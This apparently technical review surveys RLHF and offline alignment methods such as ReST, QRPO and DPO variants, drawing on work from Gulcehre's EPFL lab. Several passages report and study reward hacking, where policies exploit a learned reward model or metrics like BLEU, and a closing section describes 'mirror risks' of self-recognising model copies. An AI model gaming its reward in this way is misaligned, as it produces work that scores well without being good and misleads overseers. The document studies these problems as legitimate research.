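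ReST also reduced the need for best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. The best ReST policy needed fewer than ten candidates to match the reward that the supervised model reached with 200. With 200 candidates, ReST reached the maximum possible score, above that of the human reference translations. The translations may have been excellent, or the reward model may no longer have distinguished good translations from ones it overrated.

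### Did ReST avoid reward hacking?

Gulcehre and colleagues describe offline methods as less prone to reward hacking than online ones. A plausible reason is that filtering limits how far the policy can drift, much as a KL penalty would. If a tenth of a policy's samples pass the filter, perfect imitation makes each of those answers ten times as probable, and no answer can gain more. Keeping the human translations in the dataset also limits drift. But a second Grow step with the same pass rate raises the maximum gain to a factor of 100, and the filter keeps both good translations and ones that the reward model scores too highly.

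The team's evidence against PPO comes from BLEU, an older metric that counts the words and phrases a translation shares with a human reference. PPO's BLEU score fell by nearly 8 points, while ReST's didn't change. The researchers call this a potential sign of reward hacking. However, reward hacking normally produces a large rise in reward, and PPO's reward was only 0.7 points above behaviour cloning's. A badly tuned PPO run could produce the same results. The researchers also report that PPO quickly learned to exploit BLEU and another metric, BLEURT, when these served as the reward, but they give no figures.

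In a more direct test, human raters saw a source sentence with one translation from the supervised model and one from a version of ReST, and scored each translation from 0 to 6. Every version of ReST scored significantly higher than the supervised model. But the raters' ranking of the versions differed from the ranking by reward. Raters gave the highest scores to versions with one Grow step, although a second step increased the reward further. They also gave high scores to a version with a KL penalty and a learned value function, even though plain behaviour cloning earned more reward.

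The researchers suspect that the reward model became less reliable as the policy moved away from the reward model's training data. That data consisted mostly of good translations, and its scores for poor ones varied widely. Although the team had tested the reward model on shuffled and repeated sentences before using it, repeating a sentence sometimes raised its score regardless of translation quality.

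These results weaken the claim that offline training protects against reward hacking. One round of ReST produced real improvements, but further rounds brought back the reward hacking that the method was supposed to reduce. Gulcehre and colleagues suggest collecting new human ratings between Grow steps and retraining the reward model on them, as Cabi and colleagues had done with robots, but they left this for future work.

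### Why plain imitation beat the other losses

Given Gulcehre's earlier research, the most surprising result was that the simplest loss, behaviour cloning (BC) on filtered data, worked best. The team also tried three offline RL losses in the Improve step, two of which used learned value functions. All three beat the supervised model, but none achieved as much reward as BC. In their slides, Gulcehre and Cevher call the Improve step "very similar to filtered BC".

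Part of the explanation is that writing text is deterministic, because adding a given word to a given sentence always produces the same result. In a game of chance, filtering by outcome can favor lucky results. If one action always earns a reward of 0.8 and another earns 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, a threshold of 0.9 keeps only examples of the second, even though its average reward is only 0.5. This can't happen in translation, where the same translation of the same sentence always gets the same score. Filtering therefore keeps outputs that reliably score well, so a value function has less to add. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) also describes language tasks as deterministic, and cites recent work in which imitation still performed well on long tasks. The theoretical guarantee behind that result assumes that training finds the exact minimum of the loss, which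 neural networks can't ensure.

Methods that estimate action values ($Q$) failed more clearly. The policy chooses among 32,000 tokens at each step, and the only reward comes at the end. Policies based on Q-functions did worse than the supervised model even when they started from its parameters. The failed attempts included one-step methods in the style of behaviour value estimation, which Gulcehre had developed for Atari. Estimating $V$, a single value for each partial translation, worked better, and two of the losses that beat the supervised model used such estimates.

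Decision transformers didn't bring notable improvements either. They learn to predict actions from the reward that followed, and at test time the user asks for a high reward. Gulcehre and colleagues cite earlier findings that such models tend to learn poor policies when rewards are rare and can take any value on a scale.

According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an offline algorithm that can't beat behaviour cloning may have too little information in its data or may be overfitting its value estimates. The second explanation fits here. The team's value functions ranked the training examples almost exactly as the reward model did, with a rank correlation above 99%. But Gulcehre and Cevher say in their slides that it is "incredibly hard" to learn a value function that generalizes well for language.

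### The case for value functions in dialogue

The Berkeley researcher Sergey Levine is more hopeful about value functions in *Offline RL and Large Language Models*, an essay written soon after ChatGPT's release. He imagines a log of technical support chats in which one expert puts an angry customer in a good mood but fails to fix the problem, while another is good at repairs but less charming. A filter that keeps only successful chats would discard the first expert's conversation, but a value function could learn that the friendly opening made success more likely. Levine argues that an agent could then combine that opening with the second expert's repair and solve problems that no single expert in the log had solved.

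This is consistent with the ReST results because the tasks are different. A translation is one answer with one score, and two translations that start differently never arrive at the same partial sentence, so there is little to combine. In a conversation, different openings can lead to similar situations, such as a patient customer, and the other person's unpredictable replies make filtering less reliable. Levine also admits it was unclear how much data such methods would need.

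Later evidence is mixed. In *Q-SFT*, Hong, Dragan and Levine (2024) concede that offline RL doesn't reliably beat supervised fine-tuning on dialogue tasks. They suggest two reasons. First, Q-learning is unstable in large networks because its targets keep changing during training. Second, standard methods add an untrained output layer to estimate values, which discards the word probabilities the model learned in pretraining. To address this, they weight the ordinary fine-tuning loss so that these probabilities become cautious estimates of $Q$.

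They tested this on models including a 345-million-parameter version of GPT-2. In a game of twenty questions, where each wrong question costs a point, supervised fine-tuning scored −17.3, an earlier value-based method that Levine had helped develop scored −14.2, and the new one scored −13.1. On household tasks in a simulated home, the new method beat supervised fine-tuning on all six task types, while the earlier one did worse than supervised fine-tuning on four. Hong and colleagues argue that filtered behaviour cloning wastes what a model could learn from unsuccessful examples, but their results don't include a comparison with it, so they don't show that value functions beat the approach ReST uses. Researchers continue to work on value-based methods, and *Bilevel Optimization of Synthetic Trajectories for Multi-Turn LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats two of them as popular choices for multi-turn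 conversations.

### Mathematics and code

Another DeepMind team, without Gulcehre, soon applied a simplified ReST to larger models. In *Beyond Human Data*, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023) used this version, ReST-EM, to train Google's PaLM 2 models on mathematics and programming. A solution earned a reward of 1 if its final answer was correct or its code passed the tests, and 0 otherwise. With such rewards, every threshold between 0 and 1 keeps the same solutions, so a series of rising thresholds is unnecessary. ReST-EM also leaves out human solutions and restarts from the original model in every round, whereas ReST continues from the latest policy.

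The "EM" stands for expectation-maximization, a standard statistical method that alternates between two steps. Here, the first step samples solutions and keeps the correct ones, and the second makes those solutions as probable as possible. In theory, each round raises or maintains a lower bound on the probability of success.

The models wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. Singh and colleagues kept at most ten correct solutions per problem so that easy problems wouldn't dominate. Accuracy on new problems rose by about 6 percentage points for both a small PaLM 2 model and the largest one. The largest reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples. That gap is small, and Singh and colleagues noticed some unexplained variation in another experiment that they lacked the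 resources to repeat.

Training on the model's own solutions also worked better than training on human ones, even when both sets covered the same problems with one solution each. The researchers suggest that the model's own solutions may be easier to learn from because they are closer to what it would normally write.

More rounds didn't always help. On programming problems, most of the gain came in the first round, and test scores fell in the second even as performance on the training problems kept rising. Singh and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting, since there were only 2,342 training problems. Restarting from the original model made little difference on those problems but much improved results on a separate programming benchmark. Slides from a Stanford course on reinforcement learning raise a related concern that training on a model's own correct answers to a limited set of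 problems can hurt its performance on new ones. The slides contrast this approach with RL methods that also learn from incorrect answers.

Exact checks remove one source of reward hacking, because the model can't exploit a learned reward model's mistakes. They can still accept a correct answer with faulty reasoning. Singh and colleagues saw many more such cases in a variant that showed the model the correct answer first.

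### Did Meta use ReST for Llama 3.1?

One of Gulcehre and Cevher's slides is titled "llama 3.1 is using ReST for alignment", but it gives no evidence. Meta's researchers describe a similar process in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). In each of six rounds, the latest model typically wrote 10 to 30 answers to each prompt, and a reward model picked the best, a method called rejection sampling. The team fine-tuned the model on the chosen answers and other data. It then applied direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model.

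Llama 3.1's process shares ReST's main idea of alternating between sampling from an improved policy and fine-tuning on filtered outputs. Meta also collected new human preferences in every round, a remedy that Gulcehre and colleagues had left for future work. Unlike ReST, the process uses DPO and has no series of rising thresholds. There is no sign that Meta took the method from ReST. Its researchers credit a 2022 Anthropic paper for the way they selected answers and their own Llama 2 for the repeated rounds, and they don't cite the ReST paper. *Llama 2* (2023), which came out a month before ReST, already describes fine-tuning on rejection-sampled answers.

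Meta's experience supports two of the arguments for ReST. Early batches of training data had too many emojis and exclamation marks, and the team filtered out such problems before training. Meta also tried PPO and found that DPO needed less computation for large models and performed better.

The argument that ReST saves compute is weaker now than it was in 2023. *WildTrace* (2026) lists supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning as standard parts of training after pretraining, and calls group relative policy optimization (GRPO) a widely used algorithm. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need the separate value network that PPO trains. It still has to generate new answers throughout training, which is the use of compute that ReST was designed to reduce. Rejection sampling also remains in use, and the RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* includes it in the core training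 pipeline.

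## What limits of RLHF does Gulcehre describe, and what has the EPFL lab proposed?

Gulcehre describes the weaknesses of RLHF in two EPFL lectures, *Human-AI Alignment* (undated) and *Alignment and RL for LLMs* (2025, with Volkan Cevher). Much of the criticism he presents comes from other researchers. His lab's own work deals mainly with two problems: PPO agents that suddenly stop performing, and simple offline methods that can learn from comparisons but not from scores.

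### One correct answer

Both lectures teach that scaling "doesn't solve all problems magically" and that models also need training after pretraining. Gulcehre points out that a pretrained model writes a natural continuation of any prompt, even a malicious one.

Instruction tuning fixes much of this, but it treats the recorded answer to each prompt as the only correct one. Gulcehre shows students that "2 + 3?" has one right answer, while a request for a letter gently telling a five-year-old that Santa isn't real has countless good ones. Training on one recorded letter makes it more likely at the expense of all others, including better ones. Gulcehre uses the same example to explain why reward models learn from comparisons. The argument and the examples come from a 2023 lecture on instruction tuning and RLHF by the AI researcher Hyung Won Chung.

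### Problems with preferences

The 2025 lecture adds two objections to DPO, both from Mohammad Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, who proposed an alternative called IPO.

One objection to DPO is that it relies on the Bradley-Terry formula, which can't represent preferences that go in a circle. Suppose one rater ranks three answers A, B, C, another ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two raters prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so the formula predicts a 50% preference for every pair when the true figure is 67%.

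The other objection is that DPO can overfit when a preference is deterministic. If 73% of raters prefer an answer, a score gap of 1 fits their choices, but if all of them prefer it, no finite gap is large enough. DPO can then keep reducing its loss by pushing the rejected answer's probability towards zero, however strong the KL penalty is meant to be. IPO aims for a finite gap instead. The problem matters in practice because many datasets contain only one judgement per pair, which makes every preference look unanimous.

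Gulcehre and Cevher also teach a finding from the paper that introduced SimPO, another alternative to DPO. DPO scores an answer by how much more likely it has become relative to the reference model, but users see what the model is now most likely to write. After one pass of DPO training, only about half of the pairs of answers that the model ranked correctly by DPO's measure were also ranked correctly by likelihood.

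### Optimizing a learned reward too hard

The lecture illustrates reward hacking with a 2022 study by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton. Human labels are expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as a "gold standard" in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its judgements, then optimized against the proxies using PPO or best-of-N sampling. With enough optimization, the proxy's score kept rising while the gold score fell. Gulcehre and Cevher present this as a case of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. The gold standard was a neural network, so the study doesn't directly measure human satisfaction. But ReST's human raters also did not favour the versions with the highest reward.

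The two lectures say little about wider AI risk beyond warning that "poorly studied" algorithms can cause real harm in use, and neither takes a position on catastrophic risk or regulation. EPFL's *Publications* page for the lab lists only technical papers, on subjects from image generation to toxic chat in games. By contrast, *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Rando, Wang and colleagues, 2025) covers RLHF's technical flaws and also proposes standards for auditing and disclosure.

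### Why PPO's safeguard can fail

PPO limits how far each round of training can move the policy. It divides an action's new probability by its old one, and once this ratio passes a limit, that sample stops pushing the probability further. If the limit is 1.2 and a good action starts at 50%, its own sample stops raising the probability once it passes 60%. This rule, called clipping, is supposed to keep the policy within a "trust region" around the one that collected the data.

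Moalla, Miele and colleagues (2024) found in *No Representation, No Trust* that clipping fails when a network's features collapse. They trained PPO agents on six Atari games and on four tasks with simulated bodies, using two versions of the network for each body task. The feature rank, which is closely related to the effective rank in Gulcehre's 2022 study, declined in five of the six games and in seven of the eight combinations of body task and network. Performance collapsed in three of the games and three of the body tasks. In a fully collapsed network, every neuron in the feature layer was inactive, so the policy chose actions almost at random, with the same probabilities in every situation. It couldn't recover because the network had also lost much of its ability to learn.

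A small example shows how collapse makes clipping fail. Suppose the network has only one working feature, which is twice as large in state Y as in state X. The same action is good in both states and starts at 50% in each, and clipping sets a limit of 60%. Because the states share the feature, an update for one also changes the other. The action reaches the limit in Y when it is only at 55% in X. Updates from the X sample continue until the action reaches 60% in X, and by then it is at 69% in Y. If the feature were ten times as large in Y, the action would reach 98% there. A network with many independent features largely avoids this, since an update for one state has little effect on others.

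The team's remedy, proximal feature optimization (PFO), penalizes changes in the inputs to the hidden neurons during each round of training. It prevented performance collapse in the Atari games Phoenix and NameThisGame. This supports a causal link between features and collapse, but Moalla and colleagues say the link holds mainly near the point of collapse. That is compatible with the 2022 study's finding that rank is generally a poor guide to performance.

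They used small networks without normalization layers and ran no tests on language. Transformers trained with PPO may or may not fail in the same way.

### Learning from scores without fresh samples

The lab's main proposal for language models is QRPO. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) motivate it by the limits of existing methods. PPO and GRPO can learn from individual scores but need fresh samples throughout training. DPO can use old data but needs pairs, which don't record how much better one answer is than the other. It treats a preference for a program that passes nine of ten tests the same whether the alternative passes eight or none. Even when both answers in a pair are better than what the model would normally write, DPO widens the gap between their probabilities and often makes both less likely.

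The researchers also argue that ratings are easier to collect than comparisons. This partly conflicts with Gulcehre's lectures, where he says that comparisons are easier for open-ended answers.

QRPO is based on the exact solution to the RLHF objective:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{R(x,y)/\beta}$$

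$Z(x)$, the partition function, makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = R(x,y) - \beta \log Z(x)$$

If $Z(x)$ were known, the right-hand side would be a numerical target for each answer, and training could fit the model to it. DPO and similar methods avoid $Z(x)$ by subtracting the equation for one answer from the equation for another. The term cancels because both answers have the same prompt, which is why these methods need pairs.

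Estimating $Z(x)$ by sampling is infeasible at typical settings. $Z(x)$ is the average of $e^{R/\beta}$ over the reference model's answers, and at $\beta = 0.1$ each extra point of reward multiplies an answer's weight by about 22,000. Extremely rare, high-reward answers therefore dominate the average. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that if rewards follow a standard normal distribution, a reasonable estimate would take about $10^{40}$ samples.

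Their solution is to replace the reward with a quantile, the share of the reference model's answers to the same prompt that score no higher. An answer that scores at least as well as 75% of them gets 0.75. Whatever the original scores looked like, the quantiles of the reference model's own answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1, as long as ties are rare. The sum over all possible answers then becomes a simple integral:

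$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{t/\beta}\,dt = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

QRPO trains the policy $\pi_\theta$ to minimize the squared distance from the target, where $R_q$ is the quantile reward:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \mathbb{E}_{x,y}\left[\left(R_q(x,y) - \beta \log Z - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^2\right]$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, $Z$ is about 2,203. Dividing $e^{R_q/\beta}$ by this number gives the target for each answer:

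| Quantile of the answer | Target probability, relative to the reference model |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 10 times |
| 0.90 | 3.7 times |
| 0.77 | unchanged |
| 0.75 | 0.8 times |
| 0.50 | 0.07 times |

Only the top 23% of the reference model's answers should become more likely, or the top 5% at $\beta = 0.01$. Unlike ReST's filter, QRPO gives every answer its own target, so it also learns from bad ones.

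The team estimated quantiles from one to 20 reference answers per prompt, all generated before training. One to three were enough when the training answers came from a stronger model, because good answers then tend to score higher than every reference answer.

The quantile keeps the order of the scores but loses the distances between them. QRPO's reward depends on what the reference model would have written, so it is less "absolute" than the paper's language suggests. Matrenok and colleagues acknowledge that this reward shape may not suit every task and show how to transform the quantile while keeping $Z$ computable. They also note that quantiles become less informative once the model is much better than its reference, and suggest updating the reference between rounds.

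### How well QRPO works

The clearest test was on LeetCode programming problems, where the reward is the share of tests a program passes. The starting model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama, had an average pass rate of 20.9%. QRPO raised it to 32.7% and DPO to 30.2%, a modest difference given standard deviations of 1.0 and 1.4 points. REBEL, which learns from differences between rewards, reached 26.1%, and SimPO 22.3%. Fine-tuning only on correct solutions lowered the rate to 18.8%. This method resembles ReST's filtered imitation, but the team did not test ReST itself.

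For general chat, the team trained 225 models with each method and selected the best using separate validation data. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, where a language model judges the answers and a correction offsets the judge's bias toward long answers. Magpie-Air and UltraFeedback are the training datasets.

| Method | Llama, Magpie-Air | Llama, UltraFeedback | Mistral, Magpie-Air | Mistral, UltraFeedback |
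|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 47.7% | 39.4% | 42.1% | 38.8% |
| SimPO | 49.2% | 47.0% | 44.0% | 38.8% |
| REBEL | 46.3% | 39.5% | 40.7% | 31.5% |
| QRPO | 50.6% | 49.8% | 44.4% | 38.8% |

QRPO led on Llama. On Mistral, it was nearly level with SimPO on one dataset and tied with both SimPO and DPO on the other. Without the length correction, DPO beat QRPO on both Mistral datasets.

The team also examined whether the trained models favoured long answers. In the best Llama models trained on Magpie-Air, DPO and SimPO made longer answers relatively more likely, while QRPO and REBEL showed no such trend. All four used the same reward model, whose makers trained it to resist length bias. Matrenok and colleagues suggest that converting its scores into preferences reintroduces the bias. If so, the benefit comes from using scores directly rather than from quantiles, since REBEL shares it. The result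 may not hold everywhere, because correcting for length on UltraFeedback cut QRPO's Llama win rate from 65.6% to 49.8%, which suggests that those answers were long.

The best chat results also depart from the theory. The team got them with $\beta$ as low as 0.0003, where almost every training answer becomes less likely and the model must generalize to better ones by itself. The team criticizes similar behaviour in DPO. In this range, the researchers saw rapid improvement followed by sharp decline, and they advise against such low values when training a model for many tasks.

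### Is offline training enough?

Matrenok and colleagues compared QRPO only with other offline methods and left a comparison with online methods such as GRPO for future work, so their results don't show that QRPO can replace PPO or GRPO.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer indirect evidence in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama 3.1 8B with DPO on answers from the original model, the current one, or a copy refreshed every few updates. Because the loss was the same each time, the comparison mostly isolates the effect of fresh data. They also trained the model with GRPO.

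| Training | Accuracy on Math500 | AlpacaEval 2 win rate (GPT-4 judge) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 updates | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO (online) | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Offline DPO performed clearly worse than the others, especially on chat, but refreshing the data every ten updates nearly eliminated the difference. On mathematics, refreshing only every 100 updates worked as well as fully online training, though on chat, training was unstable at that interval.

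This strengthens the case for growing batch methods, the compromise behind ReST, over training on a fixed dataset. QRPO could work the same way, since its loss accepts data from any source, but Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test QRPO and used only one starting model.

### QRPO in the Apertus model

QRPO's largest published use is in Apertus, a family of open language models that EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released in September 2025. Moalla was on the core team, Matrenok was a contributor and Gulcehre was an adviser. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Apertus*, report that QRPO and DPO performed similarly on the 8-billion-parameter model, but QRPO did better on the 70-billion-parameter one. They therefore used QRPO for both, adjusting the KL penalty for the length of each answer. This is useful evidence that the method works at a larger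 scale, though it comes from a project that included QRPO's inventors.

QRPO needs only a ranking of each answer against reference answers, so the team could use different judges for different topics. An existing reward model scored answers to ordinary prompts. For controversial prompts, a language model rated answers from 1 to 9 against the Swiss AI Charter, a set of 11 principles based on Swiss constitutional values such as neutrality and consensus-building. One principle requires that humans keep ultimate control and that the AI not seek power or its own preservation.

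In a survey of 163 Swiss residents, on average 97.3% of those with an opinion agreed with each principle. High agreement is unsurprising for statements about accuracy, courtesy and preventing harm. It is weaker evidence of what people want when the principles conflict, and it doesn't show how well Apertus follows them.

### Representing different political views

A charter gives everyone the same principles. In an earlier paper, *Aligning Large Language Models with Diverse Political Viewpoints* (2024), Stammbach, Widmer and colleagues, including Gulcehre, trained a model to express the views of whichever group the user names. They found that ChatGPT gave almost the same progressive answer whichever Swiss party they asked it to represent.

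They trained Llama 3 on about 100,000 comments that parliamentary candidates had written for smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. Each prompt named a party, a language and a political question. The preferred answer was a comment from a candidate of that party, and the rejected answer came from another party. The same answer could be preferred for one party and rejected for another, which avoids forcing everyone's preferences into a single ranking. They used ORPO, which is ordinary fine-tuning with an added penalty for the rejected answer.

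The trained model's answers for different parties shared about half as much wording as ChatGPT's did. Human judges preferred the trained model's answers in about 60% of comparisons. These answers tended to do better on accuracy but slightly worse on nuance. Stammbach and colleagues propose collecting an answer for each party and having another model summarize them into a balanced overview. They also warn that political text from AI could influence elections, and call for more research and public debate before people rely on it for voting advice.

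### Can models recognize their own answers?

Of the lab's papers discussed here, *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) addresses a safety risk most directly. It describes "mirror risks". If copies of one model represented both sides in a legal dispute, a copy that recognized the other could simulate its behaviour or try to infer the opposing client's secrets.

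The team asked ten models to write questions whose answers would help them identify themselves, like a bank's security questions. All the models answered the questions without being told their purpose. Each then tried to pick out its own answer from a set of two, three or five.

None of the models could do so consistently. They mostly seemed to choose the answer they judged best. Claude 3 Opus picked its own answer over GPT-3.5's 88% of the time, but GPT-3.5 picked its own over Opus's only 30% of the time. The pattern was much the same when the researchers asked the models which answer they preferred.

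The order of the answers also affected the choice, especially when the answers were long. Llama 3 8B strongly favoured the first option and Opus the last. When an alignment method uses a language model to compare answers, their order can therefore influence the preferences the method learns from. The self-recognition result applies to models available in 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.
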